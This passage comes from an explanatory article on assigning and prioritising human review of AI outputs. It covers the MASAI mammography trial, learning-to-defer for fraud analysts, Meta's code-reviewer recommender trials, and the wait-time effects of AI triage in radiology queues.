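A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes between the two periods, such as in the radiologists, the equipment or the mix of women attending. The mix alone probably can't explain a 17% rise in detection. In PRAIM's comparison group, radiologists found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women at a first screening and 5.2 at later ones, so ten percentage points more first-time attenders would raise detection by only about 5%. The fall in false positives is more surprising, because MASAI found none. This may be because Swedish radiologists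 already recalled very few women, which left less room for improvement.

In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) warn that confounding may inflate such results. They found an average detection gain of 22% across five non-randomised studies and 13% across three randomised or paired ones. But MASAI's 29% gain is higher than both averages. The 13% average is lower because it also includes studies that used AI in other ways, so the gap between the averages is weak evidence of bias.

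### Other readers and other software

Radiologists at one centre did all of MASAI's readings, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years of experience. Only those with more than two years could read alone. Less experienced readers might do worse when reading alone, and Sánchez describes smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists could come to rely too much on AI.

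So far, the trend in MASAI goes the other way. The detection gain grew from 20% in the first report to 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI, which is plausible, but some of the growth is probably chance. Subtracting the first report's figures from the final ones gives detection rates among the later women of about 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 with double reading without AI. The double-reading rate had been 5.1 in the first report, and learning to use AI can't explain why it fell.

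The Swedish version of double reading may also be easier to replace than others. At MASAI's centre, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, whereas in Germany the two read independently. An independent second reading probably catches more cancers, so removing it could lead to more being missed.

MASAI also used one make of mammography machine and one version of Transpara. The program's scale should put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but 21% of those in the first report scored 1 and 7.2% scored 10. At a clinic where more mammograms score 10, the same rule would save fewer readings. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's images so that researchers can run them through newer versions.

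*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past cases, found that a newer version of MASAI's model gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1% with the version MASAI used. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%). Upgrading would therefore send more of the cancers that radiologists already find to a second reader, but no more of those they miss.

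Results with one product may not carry over to another. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI systems reading mammograms on their own and estimated that the AUROC in a new setting could be from 0.73 to 0.96. According to Bertolaccini and colleagues, Italy's national guideline suggests AI-based routing to one or two readers in general. Each programme would therefore have to test its own software on its own mammograms before dropping the second reader.

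## Matching outputs to reviewers by expertise and workload

MASAI's rule determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but not which ones. In most teams, who reviews an output also matters, because reviewers know different subjects and have limited time. An organisation can assign each output to the best available reviewer as it arrives, or assign a whole batch together. Assigning a batch together can prevent errors without adding staff.

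### When the best reviewer should take another case

Suppose two cases arrive, and reviewers A and B have time for one each. The table gives the chance that each reviewer decides each case correctly.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reviewer B | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A system that assigns the cases in order gives case 1 to A, who is better at it, and leaves case 2 for B. The expected number of correct decisions is then 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. If A takes case 2 and B takes case 1, the expected number is 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. The second assignment is better because A is more accurate than B by 30 percentage points on case 2 but by only 5 on case 1.

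If A had time for both cases, the total would be 1.85 correct decisions. The extra time would add only 0.05 compared with the better assignment, but would seem to add 0.30 compared with the worse one. A manager whose software assigns cases badly could therefore overestimate how much the team needs another expert.

For larger teams, let p<sub>ij</sub> be the chance that reviewer j decides case i correctly, and let x<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if case i goes to reviewer j and 0 if it doesn't. The system chooses the values of x to

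maximise Σ p<sub>ij</sub> × x<sub>ij</sub>

with two limits: every case goes to exactly one reviewer, and reviewer j gets at most H<sub>j</sub> cases. An automatic decision can count as one more reviewer, with its own accuracy and almost unlimited capacity. The threshold rule for a single output doesn't include this competition for the same people. (A later section covers systems that also decide when each case gets its review.)

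When some errors cost more than others, the system should minimise expected cost instead. If an error on case i costs L<sub>i</sub>, the sum to minimise is

Σ L<sub>i</sub> × (1 − p<sub>ij</sub>) × x<sub>ij</sub>

Weighting errors by their severity can change which reviewer should take which case. Suppose an error causes a loss of 100 on case 1 and 10 on case 2. If A takes case 1 and B takes case 2, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 + 0.40 × 10 = 9. If they swap, it is 0.10 × 100 + 0.10 × 10 = 11, so A should now take case 1. A's error rate is lower than B's by 0.05 on case 1 and by 0.30 on case 2, so A should take case 1 only if an error there causes more than six times the loss of an error on case 2.

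There are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten cases to ten people, one each, but software doesn't have to try them all. With limits this simple, the task is a transportation problem, which standard methods solve exactly and quickly. Finding out how accurate each reviewer would be on each case is much harder.

### Estimating accuracy from one decision per case

Learning to defer means training a system to choose whether to decide each case itself or pass it to a person. Older methods handed over any case the model was unsure about, even if people also found it difficult. Learning to defer also accounts for how likely the person is to be right.

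In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) list three problems that keep companies from using most versions of learning to defer. Versions for several experts usually assume that every expert has judged every training case, which would be very expensive. They ignore how many cases each expert can handle, so an expert who was best at everything would get all the work. They also treat all errors as equally costly.

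Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Their system, DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework), works in five steps:

1. The company collects past cases. Each record contains the details of the case, the name and decision of the one expert who handled it, and the correct answer.
2. A "human expertise model" learns to predict, from the details of a case and the identity of an expert, whether that expert will decide it correctly.
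3. A separate classifier estimates the probability of fraud. If it puts that probability at 30%, automatically rejecting the application has a 30% chance of being right, and automatically accepting it has a 70% chance.
4. During training, both models give more weight to cases where an error would cost more.
5. For each batch, such as a day's alerts, a manager enters how many cases each person can take. A constraint solver, which is software that searches for the best solution within fixed limits, then gives each case to one person or to the classifier.

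One expertise model covers the whole team, with each analyst's identity as an input so that it can still pick up individual strengths. If most analysts struggle with a certain kind of application, the model can learn this from everyone's decisions, whereas a separate model for each analyst would have far fewer examples.

Capacity matters only in the last step, so the company doesn't have to retrain anything when someone is ill. Alves and colleagues also train the classifier on all the cases instead of specialising it for the ones it will probably keep. A specialised classifier might be more accurate on a normal day, but it would do badly when half the team was away and it had to take over their cases.

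The published formula has a weakness in how it handles cost. Step 4 makes the models more careful about the costlier type of error, but the solver then adds up the resulting probabilities as if every case had the same amount at stake. That makes no difference when choosing a reviewer for one case. It can matter when two cases compete for the same reviewer, as the example with costs of 100 and 10 shows. In the paper's main setting, an application with a 50% chance of fraud has about five times as much at stake as one with a 5% chance. Multiplying each probability by the case's expected stakes would correct this, and might give better results than the ones Alves and colleagues report. (Their printed formula also says to minimise the sum, but the text makes clear that they mean maximise.)

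### Tests with simulated fraud analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated analysts and synthetic bank-account applications. The applications came from a public set of one million generated from anonymised real ones, and about 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the analysts or the classifier then accepted or rejected each one.

Each scenario had nine analysts. A formula set each analyst's chance of error based on the details of the application and the alert model's score. Every analyst had a history of about 2,900 decisions on randomly assigned alerts. In the tests, the nine analysts and the classifier each received roughly a tenth of the alerts.

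The researchers compared DeCCaF with random assignment and with an earlier method that trains a separate model for each expert. The earlier method sends each alert to the highest-scoring expert whose quota isn't full. The table gives the average weighted number of errors per 100 alerts, where accepting one fraudulent application counts as 1.

| Honest applications flagged | Cost of rejecting an honest applicant | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Separate model per expert | DeCCaF |
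|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, apparently relative to the method with separate models. The table gives an average reduction of about 13% compared with random assignment. Random assignment is a useful second comparison because the separate models did no better than it in three of the six scenarios.

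DeCCaF differs from the earlier method by using a shared expertise model and assigning the whole batch together. The researchers credit the shared model for the improvement, but some of it could come from the joint assignment. Testing separate models with the same solver would have shown how much the joint assignment contributed.

In the first row, the comparison between DeCCaF and random assignment was inconclusive. When rejecting an honest applicant cost only 0.011, the expertise models also did worse than chance at predicting which of an analyst's decisions would be correct. DeCCaF still lowered costs by 15% in one of the two scenarios with that cost, possibly by choosing the right cases for the classifier, whose accuracy was easier to predict.

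Each scenario had only one team of simulated analysts. The researchers ran 25 variations of each scenario, with different past assignments and daily quotas, but these can't show how much the results would change with a different team. Simulated analysts also don't get tired or learn from experience. The formula for their errors uses data available to the expertise model, whereas a real analyst's mistakes might depend on things missing from that data, such as a phone call or a bad night's sleep.

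A real bank would also face the selective-labels problem in the first step, because it often never learns whether a rejected application was fraudulent. These missing outcomes would distort its estimates of each analyst's accuracy.

If the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate may also rise above the rest of the team's, making them look worse than they are. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides new training data. Some of those cases will go to analysts who are less likely to get them right, so the bank will make a few extra errors.

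### Three randomised trials at Meta

Code review has better field evidence. Many software companies use a recommender, a program that suggests colleagues to review a change, and the author usually makes the final choice. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised trials at Meta from 2022 and 2023. The trials predate the surge in agent-written code at the company, so their results are about changes written by people.

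| What Meta tested | Size | Time in review | Time reviewers spent viewing each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more accurate recommender | 82,000 changes | No significant change | No significant change |
| Ranking busy reviewers lower | 28,000 authors | No significant change | No significant change |
| Naming one person as well as a team | 12,500 authors | Down 11.6% | No significant change |

"Time in review" includes waiting and active reviewing but excludes the time the author spends revising the change. It therefore measures review delay better than the usual time from submission to merge.

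Meta's old system for recommending reviewers relied mainly on who had written or reviewed the affected files, and engineers complained that it suggested them for projects they had left. Its replacement was trained on 4.3 million examples. One of the top three reviewers it suggested took part in the review 73% of the time, up from 59% with the old system.

This measure, which Rigby and colleagues call accuracy, is based on who did the review, not on whether they reviewed the change correctly. The most useful predictor was how long a colleague had spent looking at the same author's changes in the past 90 days, which accounted for 34% of the model's predictive power. The number of reviews assigned to the colleague accounted for another 31%, and having worked on the files before for only 5%. These shares are approximate because some of the predictors overlap, but the recommender seems to have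 learned mostly who usually reviews for whom. DeCCaF is instead meant to estimate the chance that a person will be right.

In many cases, the recommender probably named the person the author would have asked anyway, which would explain why better suggestions didn't speed up reviews. Rigby and colleagues cite an earlier study in which authors found suggestions obvious 52% of the time at Microsoft and 63% at the software company JetBrains. Authors at Meta clicked on the new recommender's suggestions 27% more often, but it was also much faster. The slowest tenth of its suggestions took at least 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.4 seconds before, so more of them arrived before the author had chosen someone.

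In the second trial, Meta tried to move work away from busy reviewers by dividing each candidate's score by a workload penalty:

adjusted score = original score ÷ e<sup>θ × workload</sup>

Workload was the time a person had spent reviewing in the past week, and θ controls the strength of the workload penalty. Meta set θ fairly low, at 0.1, and let the penalty reorder only the top five suggestions, to avoid recommending someone just because they had nothing to do.

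The recent workload of the top-ranked reviewer fell by 18%, compared with the 73% researchers had predicted from testing the same method on past data. The prediction assumed that authors would accept the new order, but in the trial, the share who clicked on the top suggestion fell by 10 percentage points. Authors often skipped a less busy colleague who didn't seem suitable and picked someone further down the list. Across the top three suggestions, the change in workload was too small to distinguish from chance, but Meta still adopted the system.

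The third trial had the clearest result, an 11.6% drop in time in review. When authors at Meta send a change to a whole team, everyone may assume that a colleague will handle it, which psychologists call the bystander effect. For authors in the test group, software randomly picked one of the recommender's top three choices and added that person as a reviewer. People spent about as long looking at each change as before, so most of the saving presumably came from shorter waits.

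One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work. The researchers found no significant increase in time in review for changes that already had an individual reviewer, so the faster reviews don't seem to have delayed the others.

The trial doesn't show how much the recommender contributed. Meta could have measured this by adding a group in which the software picked a team member at random. If those reviews had been just as fast, a company could get the same benefit from a rota.

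### What viewing time can't show about quality

Meta tracked viewing time in all three trials to make sure that reviewers didn't start approving changes with barely a look. Viewing time is a reasonable check for rushing, but it doesn't measure whether reviewers caught as many errors. Someone who doesn't know the code may spend ten minutes on a change and miss a bug that an expert would find in the same time. This limitation matters most in the workload trial, which was meant to send some changes to people who ranked lower on the original score.

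The trials also didn't report reverts, production incidents or defects found later. They found no significant change in viewing time, but this doesn't show that it stayed the same. Unlike MASAI's researchers, Rigby and colleagues didn't decide in advance how large a drop they would accept, and they don't give the range of changes that their data could rule out. With samples this large, the trials would probably have detected a big drop but could have missed a small one.

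### Does spreading the work speed up review?

According to Rigby and colleagues, review time at Microsoft fell by 14% to 21%, depending on the project, after the company began to rank reviewers lower when they had many open reviews. Engineers at the telecoms company Ericsson tried a similar recommender. It predicted past reviewers fairly well, but after examining its suggestions for 47 changes by hand, the engineers concluded that it wouldn't reduce workload or delays and decided not to deploy it. Both companies' results concern human-written code.

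Microsoft's larger effect may come from a stronger intervention. Its system apparently assigned the top-ranked reviewer directly, whereas Meta let the author choose. Microsoft's workload penalty also looks steeper, although the two aren't directly comparable because Meta measured workload in different units. Microsoft counted open reviews and set θ to 0.5, so a reviewer with four needed an original score 7.4 times that of a colleague with none to rank equally.

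Balancing workloads also might not help at all. Earlier research that Rigby and colleagues describe found that reviews take longer when the reviewer has a long queue, but also that the most active reviewers respond fastest. Moving a change from a busy reviewer to one who seldom reviews could therefore shorten the queue but lengthen the wait for a review.

Balancing is also meant to keep a few people from doing most of the work. In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) studied more than 80,000 past reviews from five large open-source projects. On average, the busiest 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews. The researchers then simulated replacing one reviewer on each change with someone chosen by a recommender.

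The study measured three outcomes. The first was knowledge, meaning the share of the changed files that the reviewers had written or reviewed before. The second was how unevenly the work was spread, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone does the same amount and approaches 1 if one person does everything. The third was the number of files at risk, which are files that at most one remaining developer knows.

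| Who replaces the original reviewer | Knowledge of the files | Inequality of workload | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who recently reviewed the files | +10.6% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| Someone who would learn the most | −41.3% | −20.2% | +71.5% |
| An expert with few open reviews (Microsoft's method) | +7.4% | −11.3% | +45.9% |
| A combined method, SofiaWL | +3.0% | −12.4% | −27.6% |

Microsoft's method spread the work more evenly but increased the number of files at risk by almost half. People with few open reviews often contribute little to the project and may soon leave, taking their knowledge with them. SofiaWL avoids some of this risk by checking how many people know each file. If a change includes a file that two or fewer people know, it chooses someone who would learn from the review and has contributed regularly over the past year. Otherwise it uses Microsoft's method.

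In one project, the programming language Rust, the share of reviews done by the busiest 20% of reviewers fell from 84% to 68% with SofiaWL, and to 59% with Microsoft's method.

These figures are probably too optimistic because the simulation assumes the recommended person always does the review. At Meta, that kind of assumption led to an overestimate of the fall in workload by a factor of four. Rigby, who worked on both papers, and the other researchers at Meta say their trial casts doubt on the simulation for this reason.

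SofiaWL's effect on inequality also depends heavily on how few people must know a file before the method starts spreading knowledge of it. With a threshold of two people, it lowers inequality by 12.4%. When Hajari and colleagues changed the threshold to one or three, the reduction was only about 3% or 2%, respectively. It's hard to see why such a small change should remove most of the benefit, especially since Microsoft's method alone achieved 11.3%. The result for files at risk is more stable at higher thresholds, staying between −21% and −28% for every threshold from two to eight.

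The simulation does not measure how many errors reviewers catch. Familiarity with the files is a plausible sign of a good reviewer, but someone can review a file several times without understanding it well.

### Predicting how much work a change will take

Most of these methods measure capacity or workload by counting cases, as if every review took the same time. Ten changes could take one reviewer 50 minutes and another more than three hours. Meta used the time people had spent reviewing, which avoids this problem for past work but doesn't show how long the next change will take.

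If an organisation could predict the minutes t<sub>i</sub> needed for case i, it could replace each reviewer's limit on cases with a limit on time:

Σ t<sub>i</sub> × x<sub>ij</sub> ≤ minutes that reviewer j has available

This makes the assignment problem much harder to solve exactly, because a long case may not fit into the time a reviewer has left. A general constraint solver like DeCCaF's would be more useful here than in the simpler version. But the method depends on decent predictions of review time, and recent studies have produced conflicting results on whether software can make them before a review starts.

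In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to public projects. They added up the reviews and comments on each one and labelled the 20% with the highest totals as high-effort. They then trained a model to predict this label from information available at submission, such as the number of changed lines, the file types and whether the description included a plan.

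The model's AUROC was 0.96, and the 20% of pull requests it ranked highest contained 69% of the high-effort ones. However, the number of changed lines alone gave an AUROC of 0.93, so a team could get most of the benefit without a model. The full model was more useful in projects that weren't in its training data, where its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.65 for size alone. A company using such a model on its own code can expect an AUROC closer to 0.83 at first.

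Even a perfect prediction of this label wouldn't give the minutes that the assignment formula needs. The label is the same for a careful silent approval and a careless one. Also, 28% of the pull requests merged within a minute, so probably nobody read them. Nearly all of these came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex. The model may therefore be partly predicting which changes people merge without looking, rather than which are easy to review. Dao and colleagues report that the model did about as well on agents it hadn't seen in training, so it must have learned more than the habits of Codex users.

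Dao and colleagues want projects to use the predictions as a "circuit breaker" that flags large, complex changes and quickly rejects those without a plan. This would save reviewers' time, but a change may get many comments because reviewers are finding real problems in valuable work, and rejecting it would lose that work. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could be unfair to large changes that a project needs, and suggest exceptions for those linked to a known issue. Using the same predictions to assign changes to reviewers who have time for them would avoid the problem.

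Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, are less hopeful about predicting review effort. They used the same public dataset but included human-written changes, and tried to predict the actual number of review comments and the hours until merge. Their models explained 20% of the variation in comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge, with predicted merge times off by 24 hours on average. They think much of the rest depends on factors not visible in the change, such as who is available and how the team works.

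The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because it is easier to identify changes that will attract unusually many comments than to predict how many each change will get. Time to merge is also a poor guide to active review time, which neither study measured. For now, a team could use these models to avoid giving one reviewer several very demanding changes at once, but not to schedule a reviewer's day.

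Pansuriya and colleagues also predicted which changes a project would accept. Their best models scored 0.958 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but predicting that every change would be accepted scored 0.957, because most changes in the data were accepted. The models ranked changes better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.68, but a reviewer shouldn't skip a change because of such a prediction.

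AI-written code may also change what makes someone a good reviewer. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 71% of developers at a large software company agreed that their reviews had shifted towards broader questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. These are developers' impressions, but if they are accurate, knowing what the software is supposed to do may matter more than having edited the same files.

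Half of the developers in that survey also said code review had become less useful for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. Hajari and colleagues' method counts everyone who reviews a file as knowing it. If people learn less from reviewing AI-written code, or approve it without reading it closely, the method could count several people as knowing a file when none of them could fix it.

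## Moving urgent scans to the front of the queue

Hospitals use AI triage to change the order in which radiologists read scans, because even the best reviewer for a case may get to it too late. A program checks each scan as it arrives and moves it up the list if it finds signs of an urgent condition. A radiologist still reads every scan, so triage, unlike MASAI, doesn't reduce the number of readings. It shortens the wait for some patients by lengthening it for others, and its errors cause delays rather than unread scans.

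Triage programs check scans for conditions where minutes or hours matter, such as a stroke, a collapsed lung or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 of these programs, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025).

### Waiting times with two priority classes

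Suppose one radiologist reads all the scans, always taking flagged ones first but finishing the scan in hand before starting another. Let λ be the number of scans that arrive per minute, S the average reading time, and V the average of the squared reading times. Utilisation is ρ = λ × S, and ρ<sub>f</sub> is the part of it that comes from flagged scans. If scans arrive at random, the average waits are:

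- without triage: λV ÷ [2(1 − ρ)]
- flagged scans: λV ÷ [2(1 − ρ<sub>f</sub>)]
- other scans: λV ÷ [2(1 − ρ<sub>f</sub>)(1 − ρ)]

All three formulas start from λV ÷ 2, the average time a new arrival waits for the radiologist to finish the current scan. A flagged scan also waits for any flagged scans ahead of it, which adds ρ<sub>f</sub> times the average wait for flagged scans. Solving for that wait gives the second formula. Unflagged scans wait for everything ahead of them and for flagged scans that arrive later and overtake them.

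Suppose the radiologist handles 6 scans an hour, so S is 10 minutes. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones, so V is 2S², or 200. The AI flags 10% of scans.

| | 3 scans arrive per hour | 5 scans arrive per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 50% | 83% |
| Average wait without triage | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Flagged scans | 5.3 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
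| Other scans | 10.5 minutes | 54.5 minutes |
| Time saved for flagged scans | 4.7 minutes | 40.9 minutes |

Triage saves much more time in the busier department because flagged scans skip a longer queue. The average wait over all scans stays at 50 minutes (0.1 × 9.1 + 0.9 × 54.5), since the radiologist works no faster. If flagged scans took longer to read than the others, the average wait would rise, because each long reading would hold up several short ones.

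Some hospitals might want radiologists to interrupt the scan they are reading as soon as a flagged one arrives. Flagged scans would then wait 0.9 minutes and the others 55.5 minutes. This calculation assumes that radiologists can resume an interrupted reading without losing time or making mistakes.

### When the AI misses an urgent scan

An urgent scan that the AI fails to flag waits with the ordinary ones. In the busier department, it waits 54.5 minutes on average, which is 4.5 minutes longer than without triage and 45 minutes longer than if the AI had flagged it. If the AI catches 90% of urgent scans, their average wait is

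0.9 × 9.1 + 0.1 × 54.5 = 13.6 minutes.

Urgent patients therefore wait much less on average, although one in ten of them waits slightly longer than before. An AI that flagged 10% of scans at random would catch 10% of the urgent ones, and the average wait for all urgent patients would still be 50 minutes.

A hospital could lower the AI's threshold for flagging scans so that it misses fewer urgent ones, but this produces more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of urgent scans caught from 80% to 95%, and the share of all scans flagged from 10% to 30%. The average wait for urgent scans falls from 18 minutes to 14. But an urgent scan that the AI misses waits 67 minutes instead of 54.5, because more scans go ahead of it.

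Individual scans can wait far longer than these averages. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays using arrival and reporting times from a hospital in Hamburg. The AI looked for eight findings and ranked them by urgency, with a collapsed lung first. The table gives turnaround times for X-rays that showed a collapsed lung.

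| Reading order | Collapsed lungs the AI misses | Average turnaround | Longest turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | – | 80 minutes | 890 minutes |
| AI set for few false alarms | 18% | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| AI set for few misses | 5% | 37 minutes | 1,293 minutes |
| AI set for few false alarms, with a limit on waiting | 18% | 39 minutes | 979 minutes |
| Perfect AI | 0% | 30 minutes | 320 minutes |

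Triage cut the average turnaround by more than half but lengthened the longest by almost five hours. Setting the AI to miss fewer cases didn't help, probably because its extra false alarms went ahead of the cases it still missed. The longest turnaround is a noisy measure because it comes from just one of roughly 38,000 X-rays showing a collapsed lung.

The limit on waiting moves any X-ray to the front of the list once it has waited a set time, whatever the AI's result. In the simulation, it removed most of the increase in the longest turnaround and added only about three minutes to the average. A hospital that uses triage should probably have such a limit, although the longest turnaround with it was still over 16 hours.

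### Busy departments and quiet ones

FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) generalize these calculations in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* to allow for two radiologists, different reading speeds and emergency scans that take priority over everything else. They assume that radiologists interrupt their work for flagged scans. They measure benefit as the average time saved for all urgent patients, including those the AI misses.

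In one example, a single radiologist takes ten minutes per scan, and the AI catches 95% of urgent scans and wrongly flags 12% of the others. When the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, triage saves urgent patients about 36 minutes. The paper also gives a saving of about an hour, but that is longer than the average wait without AI, which would be 40 minutes. In a quiet department, triage saves a few minutes at most. A second radiologist also reduces the benefit.

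These results may explain why field studies disagree. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group of researchers, tested the framework on real scans for pulmonary embolism. They first list earlier findings on triage for this condition. One study found a significant saving of 12 minutes, while two others found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could have been due to chance. Results varied even more for clots found by accident on scans ordered for another reason. In one study, the median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148, while another found no significant change. Triage probably helps most when nobody suspects that a scan is urgent and it would otherwise wait in a slow routine queue.

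The 2025 study compared turnaround times at one academic hospital before and after it introduced a commercial triage program. The study covered 11,252 scans from 2018 to 2022, and 1,683 of them showed a pulmonary embolism. It measured turnaround from the end of the scan to the first radiologist's preliminary report. The table gives the averages for scans that showed an embolism.

| | Weekdays, 8 am to 5 pm | Nights, weekends and holidays |
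|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 68.9 minutes | 44.8 minutes |
| After AI | 46.7 minutes | 42.0 minutes |
| Measured saving (95% confidence interval) | 22.2 minutes (5.9 to 38.6) | 2.8 minutes (−11.1 to 16.7) |
| Saving predicted for three radiologists | 29.6 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The predictions were based on the hospital's records. Scans arrived every 2.17 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times, and an ordinary scan took about 6 minutes to read. At those rates, three radiologists would be busy about 94% of the time during working hours and 64% of the time outside them.

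A fourth radiologist would lower utilisation in working hours to 71%, and Thompson and colleagues predict that AI triage would then save almost no time. With these figures, the standard formula for several readers sharing one queue gives an average wait of about 2 minutes, down from about 33, which leaves little for triage to save. The extra radiologist would help urgent patients about as much as the AI and would also help everyone else, though presumably at a much higher price. By contrast, the researchers predict that triage could save nearly an hour with one fewer radiologist at night and slightly fewer scans arriving.

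The agreement between predicted and measured time savings is encouraging, but it depends on the assumed number of radiologists. The records didn't show how many were available, and staff said there were usually three or four. If the researchers had assumed four, their prediction for working hours would have been far too low. The comparison for nights and weekends was a weak test because the confidence interval ran from an 11-minute delay to a 17-minute saving.

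Waiting in the queue also accounts for only part of the turnaround time. With three radiologists, the formula gives an average wait of about 2 minutes outside working hours, and reading a scan with an embolism took about 12 minutes. The actual average turnaround was 44.8 minutes, so roughly half an hour came from something else, which moving a scan up the list may not reduce.

The before-and-after comparison is also open to doubt because the hospital seems to have introduced the AI around the end of 2019, so most of the later period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when workloads and staffing may have changed. The researchers also had to exclude 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original total, because the recorded end of the scan came after the report. Staff entered the scan times by hand, and this error was probably most common with quick reports. The time savings in and out of working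 hours differ by 19 minutes, but the standard error of that difference is about 11, so the data only weakly support the claim that triage helps more in busy periods, although the queueing theory behind it is sound.

### Several triage programs sharing one queue

Many hospitals now use more than one triage program, and the scans each program flags delay other patients' scans. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a radiologist reading brain scans for three urgent conditions: a blocked brain artery, which causes a stroke; a subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain and the skull; and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, another type of bleeding around the brain. The simulated hospital had no AI for the third condition.

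Their settings can also go into the formulas above. The table assumes 80% utilisation, no interruptions and equal priority for all flagged scans.

| Condition | No AI | AI for blocked arteries only | AI for blocked arteries and subdural bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 minutes | 33 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Subdural haemorrhage | 120 minutes | 126 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 120 minutes | 126 minutes | 139 minutes |

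The second program greatly shortens the wait for patients with subdural bleeding and adds only about five minutes to the wait for those with blocked arteries. Patients with subarachnoid bleeding, whose cases may be just as urgent, wait 19 minutes longer than they would without AI. An evaluation of either program that looked only at its target condition would miss this delay.

These waits are long because each scan in the simulation takes 30 minutes to read. If it took ten, as in the earlier example, all the waits and delays would be a third as long. The example may also be harsher than reality, because the researchers based the accuracy of their subdural program on commercial products that detect brain haemorrhages in general, and those would probably flag many subarachnoid ones too.

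The simulation also compared two ways of ordering flagged scans. A hospital can treat them all alike, or it can rank them by condition and read suspected blocked arteries first. Ranking saved slightly more time for blocked arteries and slightly less for subdural bleeding, but made almost no difference to patients whose condition had no AI. (The next section covers queues that rank every item by the harm that builds up while it waits.)

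False alarms from one program can also delay scans that another correctly flags. With ranking, every scan the artery program wrongly flags goes ahead of scans correctly flagged for subdural bleeding. A hospital that adds a program should therefore recheck the thresholds of its existing programs. Mastrianni and colleagues checked their simulation against queueing formulas but had no data from a hospital running several programs, so nobody has confirmed the size of these delays in practice.

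### Whether patients benefit

A faster report helps a patient only if it leads to earlier or better treatment. The largest test of this, the LungIMPACT trial, found no reduction in the time to a follow-up scan. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports the trial's results for 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. AI results were available throughout, but the AI moved suspicious X-rays up the list only on randomly chosen days. The trial could therefore isolate the effect of the reading order, which MASAI couldn't do for its routing.

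The median time from X-ray to CT scan, the usual next step for suspected lung cancer, was 53 days both with and without prioritisation. The ratio of average times was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), so the data could fit a reduction of up to 7%, or about four days. Among CT scans done within two weeks, the median was eight days in both groups. The 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for their diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 without. The difference is probably small because patients spend most of those weeks waiting for appointments and scans, so reading the X-ray a few hours or days sooner hardly shortens the total.

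Stroke care has fewer long waits between scan and treatment, and triage seems to speed it up. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from a brain artery. With AI detection software, the procedure began 11 minutes sooner. Another evaluation, cited in the review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, found a 23-minute reduction in a similar measure. It also found that the treatment team learned of the scan 22 minutes sooner, so much of the gain may come from alerting the team rather than reordering the radiologist's list.

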